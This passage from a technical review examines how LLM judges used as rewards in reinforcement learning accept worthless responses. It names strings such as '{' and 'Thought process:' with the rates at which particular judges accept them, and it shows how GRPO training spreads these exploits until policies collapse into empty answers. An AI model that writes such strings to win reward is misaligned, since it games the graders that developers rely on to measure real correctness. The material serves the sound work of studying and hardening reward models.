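Indirect evidence also suggests that judges rely on their own knowledge when they should only compare two texts. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade responses by the reference they were given. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given itself.

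In that experiment, however, most errors were false negatives, in which the judges rejected responses that matched the new reference. The results show that a judge's own beliefs can override the comparison, but they don't show that this is why judges accept empty answers. Newer reasoning models were much less affected. GPT-5's accuracy on the same questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its version with built-in reasoning fell from 99.0% to 85.2%.

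### False claims, fake verdicts and a single bracket

Master keys are only some of the responses that can fool a judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 judges on 471 mathematics problems with 13 kinds of worthless response. These included punctuation, a thousand random characters, imitation system messages, unsupported claims that the answer was correct, and ready-made verdicts such as "Final Decision: Yes". Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9% of responses that claimed to be correct and gave an empty justification, such as an appeal to unnamed theorems.

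Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 1.2% across the 13 kinds, far below the 66.8% that Zhao and colleagues measured on master keys. The strings and problems differed, but the prompt probably explains much of the gap. Huang and colleagues left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense such as a random string. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, the same judge accepted blanks and punctuation on 1% to 7% of MATH problems, not far from the 0.4% that Huang and colleagues report for symbols. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge, so a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure it again.

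Some large models were still vulnerable. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version specialized for mathematics, accepted an average of 12.0% of the worthless responses, ten times the general model's rate. Even the general model accepted 10.0% of the imitation system messages.

In one case, a judge accepted the response "{" when the correct answer was 0.3. Its written explanation described the response as a set containing the number 0.3 and argued that a set with one element is equivalent to that element. The judge had apparently combined the bracket with the reference answer. The argument looks reasonable on its own, but the response contains no number, so judges' explanations can mislead readers who don't also check the responses.

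That judge was R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for grading. Fine-tuning improved its grading of ordinary answers that a rule-based checker had failed to accept. It recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But its average acceptance rate for worthless responses also rose, from 12.3% to 18.8%. Huang and colleagues conclude that training made the judge more fragile, though they gave the question only to the trained judge and not to the original model, which may account for part of the increase.

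The two versions of xVerify, another fine-tuned judge, accepted only 0.1% and 0.4% of the worthless responses. Unlike most of the other judges, xVerify gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that this gives a misleading response less opportunity to influence the judge. An immediate verdict is not enough on its own, since Qwen2.5-72B also replied with a bare YES or NO when it accepted two-thirds of the master keys. xVerify's resistance may come from combining immediate verdicts with fine-tuning on graded answers, but too few judges of this kind have been compared to be sure.

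### Seven judges in 2026

The most recent of these audits shows that the problem has not disappeared with newer models. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven judges on the same 471 problems, with one fixed string for each of Huang and colleagues' categories except gibberish, for which they generated new random characters each time. They added "Thought process:" as a fourteenth category. For six of the judges, they also measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong answers, using 1,000 ordinary responses. The table shows five of the seven judges, along with Qwen3.8-27B, which Lyu and colleagues audited separately:

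| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 13% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.7% | 69% | 86% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5% | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | not measured | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not measured | 0% | 1.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B and xVerify are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-7B accepts a lone bracket on more than two-thirds of problems, while xVerify accepts it on almost none. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the least accurate judge in the table, accepts each of the two strings less often than its fine-tuned version does.

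Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the bracket on 84.7% of problems and an imitation system message on 0.6%. A developer who tested only a few of the best-known master keys could have missed its one serious weakness. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "True" on 0.4% of problems, "Thought process:" on 1.5% and none of the other strings. Both models came out in 2026 and received the same prompt, so a judge's release date is a poor guide to its safety. Lyu and colleagues had switched off Qwen3.6's built-in reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether it would accept the bracket with reasoning on.

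These results also weaken the case for removing the question as a general remedy. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.6 never saw the question in this audit, so neither could have solved it. Zhao and colleagues found that, without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on only 12.1% of MATH problems, compared with 86% in this audit. The two studies used different problems and prompt wording, and either could have made a large difference.

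Averages over several strings can hide a problem of this size. Huang and colleagues drew a symbol at random for each problem, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 8.3% of these responses because most symbols failed. The bracket alone succeeded 69% of the time. Lyu and colleagues found that one string's acceptance rate could differ from its category's average by as much as 67 percentage points. They audited single strings because a policy learns to repeat the particular string that earned a reward. Whether it does so also depends on how often it already writes that string, which their measure of exposure includes.

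### Training a judge to reject empty answers

To address this, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned judges on examples of empty answers. They sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically introduces the solution without carrying out any of it. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations. The researchers labeled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and checked that none matched the ten master keys. They then added the sentences to the original 160,000 responses and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data, calling the results Master Reward Models, or Master-RMs.

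| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 responses only | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Master-RM-7B almost never accepted a master key, even though its extra training examples were English sentences and many of the test strings were punctuation or foreign words. It also remained accurate on ordinary answers, so the extra training doesn't seem to work by making the judge reject everything. Its kappa equaled GPT-4o's, and its accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark for reference-based judges, was 94.5%, compared with 94.2% for GPT-4o.

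The second row shows that ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the problem. Adding the truncated answers mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%. The labels for the 160,000 responses came from Qwen2.5-72B, a judge that accepts two-thirds of master keys, yet the new judge did not inherit this weakness, perhaps because the original data contained few answers without content for the larger model to mislabel.

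The ten keys are a rather easy test for this remedy, because a truncated first sentence closely resembles a reasoning opener. Zhao and colleagues did not test the Master-RMs on Huang and colleagues' false claims, fake verdicts or imitation system messages. They leave phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that announce a final check, to future work. A response that restates the problem at length, defines its variables and stops before reaching an answer would also be much less like a single opening sentence.

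Gupta and Joshi point out a larger gap, which is that Zhao and colleagues tested their remedy only on fixed responses and never used a Master-RM as the reward in training. The tests show that the judge rejects ten strings known in advance, but a policy in training would have thousands of updates in which to find other strings that the judge accepts.

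## How training amplifies a judge's errors

A judge that accepts a colon as a solution does no damage until a policy writes colons and training makes them more common. Only some of a judge's errors lead to this. To separate them, it helps to split the score into parts, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they study judges with deliberately added biases. For response $i$ in a group of answers to one prompt,

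$$s_i = t_i + b_i + e_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the judge's score, $t_i$ is the quality the developer wants to reward, $b_i$ is bias, and $e_i$ is noise unrelated to the response.

### Which biases a policy can exploit

The consequences for GRPO follow from algebra and need no experiment. With the score split in this way, each response's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(t_i-\bar t)+(b_i-\bar b)+(e_i-\bar e)}{\sigma}$$

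where a bar marks the group's average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. A bias steers the update only through $b_i-\bar b$, the amount by which it favors one answer over the others in the group. A bonus for the policy's model family therefore cancels, as does leniency toward a whole prompt. This holds only while the scores have room to move. A judge that overrates everything by two points on a scale from 0 to 9 gives a 9 to answers worth 7, 8 and 9, and the policy can't learn which of them is best.

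Position bias varies within a group when the judge compares answers in pairs. If the software randomizes the order, good and bad answers are equally likely to get the bonus for position, and nothing the policy writes can change that. The bias then becomes noise, which still increases $\sigma$ and so shrinks the part of the advantage that comes from quality.

Length is different because the policy controls it. Suppose that four of the eight answers are concise and truly worth 7.0, and four are padded and truly worth 6.8. If the judge adds 0.5 for length, the padded answers score 7.3 and receive an advantage of about +0.94, and the concise ones receive −0.94. With a bias of only 0.1, the signs would be reversed. The padded answers get the positive advantage whenever the bias exceeds the real difference in quality, which is often small among answers from a single policy. Dividing by $\sigma$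 then removes the size of the score gap. Without noise, a gap of 0.01 points between the two kinds of answer would produce the same advantages as a gap of 3 points.

The same reasoning covers any feature. Imagine an idealized update that changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage. The average amount of a feature $f$ in the policy's answers then changes at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,t)+\mathrm{Cov}(f,b)+\mathrm{Cov}(f,e)}{\sigma}$$

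where each covariance measures how the feature and one part of the score vary together among answers to the same prompt. The noise term is zero on average. Headings, citations, a familiar style and claims to have followed the instructions can all spread through the bias term, even if they make the answers slightly worse. A feature that none of the sampled answers contains has no covariance with anything, so the policy can't learn it from that group.

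Random errors in a judge's scores do less harm than systematic ones because they average out over many updates. A systematic error pushes the model toward the same feature at every update, and as that feature becomes more common in the model's outputs, the judge makes the error more often.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze random errors in yes-or-no verdicts. They find that the direction of learning depends on the share of correct answers the judge rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. If this difference is positive, the policy improves, though more slowly when the difference is small. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. In their experiments on Python programming, validation accuracy changed direction when the difference was near zero, as predicted.

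This is another reason not to choose a judge by its agreement rate. The lenient judge in the earlier worked example accepted 98% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, a difference of 38 percentage points. The stricter judge accepted 87% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a difference of 67 points. The stricter judge would therefore give the stronger training signal even if all the errors were random, although it agreed with the humans less often.

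However, Gupta and Joshi found that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty is in place. Experiments with random errors also provide little evidence about real judges. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, randomly flipped test results in coding tasks and acknowledge that this does not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

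### What one acceptance is worth

With yes-or-no verdicts, an answer's advantage depends on how many of the other answers the judge accepts. Let $q$ be the accepted share of a group of eight. The rewards are ones and zeros with an average of $q$, and their sample standard deviation, which uses seven in the denominator, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted response therefore receives

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

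and a rejected one receives $-\sqrt{7q/(8(1-q))}$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the version for very large groups, in which the factor of 7/8 disappears.

| Accepted, out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

GRPO thus reinforces a success strongly when successes are rare, which is useful if the success is real. But the formula uses only the judge's verdicts, so an accepted colon earns the same reward as a correct proof. If a policy makes seven failed attempts at a hard problem and outputs one colon that the judge accepts, the colon receives an advantage of +2.47, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the update makes all seven attempts less likely. On an easy problem with six correct answers, one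 wrong answer and one accepted colon, the colon receives only +0.35. An accepted colon can also reduce the advantage of a correct answer, which falls from +2.47 when it is the only accepted response to +1.62 when the judge also accepts a colon, which receives the same +1.62.

Across many prompts, an accepted response gets an advantage of about 1.9 when the acceptance rate is 20%, and about 0.7 when it is 64%. In some variants of GRPO, which skip the division by the standard deviation, an accepted response gets $1-q$, where $q$ is the acceptance rate. This gives 0.80 and 0.36 at those two rates, so an accepted response to the harder prompt still gets more than twice as much as one to the easier prompt.

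If a policy has learned to write only colons and the judge always accepts them, every response gets the same reward, so the policy has no signal that could lead it back to real answers.

### A hard prompt with a KL penalty

A KL penalty is a natural defense, since it discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the best possible policy under such a penalty:

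$$p(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $a(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the starting model, $v(y)$ is its reward, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose that, on a hard prompt, the starting policy returns an empty string with probability 0.01 and the correct answer with probability 0.001. The judge accepts both, for a reward of 1, and rejects everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, acceptance multiplies a response's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000:

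| Response | Starting probability | Weight, $a\,e^{v/\beta}$ | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string, accepted | 0.01 | 220.3 | 90.5% |
| Correct answer, accepted | 0.001 | 22.0 | 9.1% |
| Everything else, rejected | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.4% |

If the judge rejected the empty string, accuracy would reach about 96%. With this single false positive, it rises only from 0.1% to 9%. A developer who saw only that improvement might still think training was going well.

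The penalty can't fix this, because it multiplies the weights of all accepted responses by the same factor. The empty string remains ten times as likely as the correct answer at any value of $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 cuts the empty string's probability to 7%, but it also cuts the correct answer's probability to 0.7%.

A less consistent error would do much less damage. If the judge accepted the string at random 77% of the time, the string and the correct answer would end up equally likely. If it accepted the string 50% of the time, the string's probability would fall to 6% and the correct answer's would rise to 90%. Small differences in the false-positive rate can therefore matter a lot over long training.

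These figures describe an ideal end point, but a real policy learns only from the responses it samples. Sampling also favors the empty string, which would appear in about 8% of the first groups of eight, compared with 0.8% for the correct answer. Without a KL penalty, the empty string could take over completely. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the correct answer that starts out most probable eventually displaces all the other correct answers, and the same mathematics applies to the empty string because GRPO can't distinguish correct answers from wrongly accepted ones.

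### Exposure and the first exploited pattern

Training favors the empty string in this example because the policy already writes it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report the opposite case in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They altered a rule-based checker for arithmetic so that it accepted any response containing the word "python". This ruined the training of three models, but a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained about as well as with a correct checker because it never wrote the word.

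Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain this mathematically. In their simplified model of training, with one prompt and exact gradients, a response contributes to its own growth in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Wrong rewards for very improbable responses therefore have little effect. Wrong rewards below the average are usually harmless too, because they don't lead the policy to favor those responses. Some errors even help. For example, a low reward for a mediocre answer can keep the policy from settling on it. But the guarantee for improbable responses weakens exponentially with the length of training, so it offers little reassurance about long runs.

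Lyu and colleagues tested whether this kind of reasoning can predict what a policy will exploit. They measured each pattern's exposure, the rate at which the starting policy writes the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts half the time is rewarded 2.56 times per step on average. They hypothesized that the policy would exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first.

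Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of the 14 categories of worthless answers in Lyu and colleagues' audit of the judges. The researchers therefore planted such answers by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with strings from the audit. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so the same string was common in one version and rare in another, while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

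They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. A hidden rule-based checker measured real correctness. Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges, nine used three other judges and three had no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited if the share of responses that contained it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

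Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. Exposure is a pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy wrote it. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six of the 12 runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often came first in only two. In five, the pattern that came first was highest on neither measure. None of the three runs without planted patterns had any exploitation.

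Exposure also predicted the timing of exploitation. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, and the time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted curve gives about step 140 for two rewarded responses per step and about step 70 for four. This suggests that a pattern takes over after the judge has rewarded it a certain number of times. That number is only approximate, since it ranged from 234 to 804 for the patterns that took over in the main runs.

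The planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far more than a developer would plausibly include by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two patterns each, at a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair, with the pattern that the policy exploited first in bold:

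| Judge | Planted pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | **"{"** | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | **Claim of authority** | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim with empty justification | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | **Claim with empty justification** | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 |
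| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Imitation system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 |

Before each of six training runs, Lyu and colleagues used exposure to predict which pattern would be exploited first, and recorded the prediction. All six predictions were correct. The claim with an empty justification was exploited first when it was more common, but not when it was rare. The judge accepted it 90% of the time in both cases, so an audit of the judge alone could not have predicted both results.

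### Hard prompts, patches and takeovers

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues ran each combination of core judge and policy version on both hard and easy problems, for 12 pairs of runs. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems only. No pair showed exploitation on the easy problems only. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 but did not spread.

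The advantage formula explains much of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit earned an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. Rejections count too, so the effect of training on a string depends on how its acceptance rate compares with the judge's overall rate. A string accepted 61% of the time does much better than average when the judge accepts 21% of responses overall, and the policy learns to write it more. When the judge accepts 64% overall, the same string does slightly worse than average and tends to fade. Lyu and colleagues built this comparison into a second score, which separated exploited from unexploited patterns somewhat better than exposure did. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, but acceptance rates still differed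 between them within a single source.

This result is awkward for developers because hard problems are also where the policy has the most to learn. It suggests that a judge could seem safe in a trial on easy prompts and then fail on harder ones.

Blocking a known weakness offered little protection. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had previously exploited, and the policy switched to another with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted none. In the remaining run, the pattern predicted by exposure was an imitation system message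 that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of responses overall, so the message had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt.

Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy learns first. In six runs, the policy later learned another pattern, and in every case the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the policy first learned to write "{" at step 40 in both two-pattern runs. It learned "Thought process:" at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and this opener had replaced the bracket by the end. The judge accepts the bracket 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so once brackets make up most of a group, "Thought process:" gets a positive advantage. This requires the policy to still write the opener occasionally. In another run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared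 from the policy's responses, and the first pattern remained.

This is good evidence that exposure matters, since changing only how often the policy wrote a pattern changed which pattern came to dominate. But it comes from a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of that policy. Researchers already knew about the planted patterns, and a larger policy might find others that no audit has measured. Planting patterns shows what happens once a policy writes one often enough, but not how a policy starts writing it.

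### Why high agreement doesn't limit the damage

A judge's agreement rate can fall when only the answers change, as in the earlier worked example. The fall is much steeper in the KL example. The judge's only mistake there is to accept the empty string, so it judges 99% of the starting policy's responses correctly, but after optimization it judges fewer than 10% correctly.

A judge's initial agreement rate can guarantee a good outcome only if it is extremely high. At the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, the share of responses that the judge gets wrong can grow by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Keeping that share below 10% for certain would require a starting error rate below about one in 220,000, which human graders could establish only by labeling an enormous sample. With no KL penalty, even that error rate would not guarantee a good outcome. Most errors would never grow so much,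 but the agreement rate doesn't show which ones would.

Egashira and colleagues show how little an error rate reveals about the result of training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on sums of decimal numbers with a checker that was correct except for one added kind of error:

| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
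| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while accepting wrong answers that contained one particular word lowered it by 85, even though the checker's false-positive rate was initially very low. The policy learned to write imitation Python code with an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, so accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse.

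The damage also depends on what kind of answer the rewarded feature tends to appear in. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. When the checker rewarded "reason step by", which was fairly common and tended to appear in wrong answers, the policy ended up repeating its instructions and got only 2% of the sums right. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in wrong answers but was about half as common at the start. It became rarer during training, and accuracy reached 89%. Master keys are an extreme case because they contain no answer, so a policy that learns to write them gets every prompt wrong where it does so.

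Another experiment used a checker that wrongly accepted answers close to the correct number. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of that number, its initial false-positive rate fell, but training went worse. The likely reason is that accepting errors on both sides pushed the policy in no consistent direction, while accepting them on one side trained it to overestimate or underestimate.

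Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a scalar reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. They also show that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers, which probably reduces the problem of small differences, but it also enlarges any noise in the scores.

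Lyu and colleagues found the same weakness in real judges. Across their four core judges, accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than chance at predicting which judges the policy would exploit. Four judges are too few to conclude that accuracy is harmful, but one particularly clear comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version fine-tuned for grading, which was more accurate on ordinary answers. On hard problems, with the same starting policies, the policy exploited the original judge in one of three runs and the fine-tuned judge in all three.

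## Training against judges of correctness

Lyu and colleagues had to plant worthless answers in a policy before training could make them spread, but in the accidental run that led Zhao and colleagues to study master keys, the policy learned one without planting. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions gathered from the web, using REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. The policy generated four responses to each question, and Qwen2.5-72B judged them against a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting policy surged.

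Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.3% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3.0% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Almost all the remaining responses were similar opening phrases. The judge marked about 90% of the responses as correct, although almost none contained an answer.

Many real solutions begin with such a phrase, so the policy only had to stop after the first line. The run included a KL penalty, but its weight of 0.01 was evidently too small to prevent the collapse.

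Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on MATH problems in which training collapsed in five of ten runs with different random seeds, and 88% of the judge's false positives were empty outputs. A judge can therefore seem safe in one run and fail in another, so a single run is not enough to estimate how often training collapses.

### Rules backed up by a judge

In mathematics, a rule-based program can often check answers in place of a judge. Huang and colleagues found that nearly everything these programs accept is correct, but that they also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the answer key has π/4. On responses from a strong reasoning model, one popular checker recognized 95% of the correct answers to MATH problems, 88% of those in Skywork-OR1, a harder collection, and only 47% of those in WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance. The checkers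 also missed more correct answers as the models being graded improved, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which a judge reviews only the answers that the rules reject. Correct answers that the rules accept never reach the judge, so it cannot wrongly reject them. The hybrid does not protect against master keys, because the rules reject all of them and pass them to the judge.

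Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, using 8,192 responses per step. Training on the DeepscaleR problems with only rules to check answers raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0. Adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as an off-the-shelf judge raised the average to 57.3 and lengthened training by about a quarter. The gap did not shrink with further training, so the rules' rejection of correct answers did more than slow learning.

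They expected R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, their fine-tuned version of this judge, to do even better because it graded ordinary answers more accurately. The table compares it with General-Verifier, a judge that another group fine-tuned. For the two mathematics collections, the scores are from each run's best checkpoint.

| Training data | Test | Before training | Rules only | Rules and General-Verifier | Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier |
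|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On DeepscaleR, the reward from R1-Distill-Verifier suddenly rose at around step 450. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, their reference evaluator, grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's scores did not rise with the reward, and they fell steeply toward the end of the run. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The figure of 55.6 leaves out most of the damage because it comes from the best checkpoint, and a developer with no answer key would not have known to stop there.

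The same thing happened at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, where the gap between the two rewards reached about 0.2 and the policy scored slightly worse than before training. The real gaps may have been somewhat larger, because GPT-4o also accepts some empty answers, even though its kappa with human annotators is 0.93 on ordinary responses.

The policy never exploited the off-the-shelf judge, although that judge also accepted many worthless answers in static tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the judge's weaknesses. Another explanation, from Lyu and colleagues' later audit, is that the off-the-shelf judge accepts a lone bracket as an answer far less often than the fine-tuned one does.

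Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, which had resisted nearly all their static attacks. It is what they call a discriminative judge, which gives a verdict without written reasoning; judges that write out their reasoning are generative. Throughout training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems reached 21.7% in the final steps, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint trained with the off-the-shelf judge and 15.3% with rules alone.

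This is the best result in the study for a judge that had already passed a robustness test. However, it comes from one run, and the lead over the off-the-shelf judge is small for a test of 30 problems. Immediate verdicts also don't guarantee safe training, since the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run gave them too. Generative judges don't always fail, either. General-Verifier writes out its reasoning and accepted 18% of gibberish answers in static tests, yet the policies trained with it outscored those trained with rules alone on all three collections.

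The problem also arises when judges check an agent's actions rather than written solutions. In reinforcement learning experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which led the judge inside a correctness checker to accept them.

### Judges without a reference answer

In the mathematics runs above, the judge was given the correct answer. A judge without it has to work out whether a solution is right, and may accept even an ordinary wrong one.

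*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math problems from GSM8K and judge its own answers, then used direct preference optimization to train the model toward the answers it had accepted. Zhou kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead used the correct answers to choose the preferred responses, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method.

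The size of such a gap depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $F$ the judge's false-positive rate and $N$ its false-negative rate, then the share of answers that the judge accepts, $p$, exceeds accuracy by

$$p - a = (1-a)F - aN$$

The gap therefore cannot exceed $1-a$. Zhou's policy came close to this limit, with a gap of 0.74 out of a possible 0.79. When the model could reason at length, its starting accuracy was 84% and the gap reached only 0.09.

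Zhou's model judged itself, with reasoning suppressed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used separate judges with fixed weights and let the policies write out their solutions. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on 2,000 GSM8K solutions. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards, in 12 combinations of judge and policy. Each judge read the problem and the solution and answered whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No". Training used GRPO with 64 responses per step, no KL penalty and 150 to 250 steps.

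None of the 12 pairs gained more than 0.04 in average accuracy on 200 held-out problems at any evaluation. The judge accepted more of the held-out answers in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded this. To measure how deep the exploitation went, Wang set a threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracked how many wrong answers passed it:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

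$F_0$ is the false-positive rate at the start, and $F$ is the rate later in training. When Qwen2.5-7B judged the smaller policy, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, which is 0.37 of the way to accepting every wrong answer. The table shows seven of the pairs, with depth measured over steps 101 to 150. AUC is the probability that the judge initially scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

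| Judge | Policy | AUC | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Judge accepts, start → step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
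| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 0.41 |

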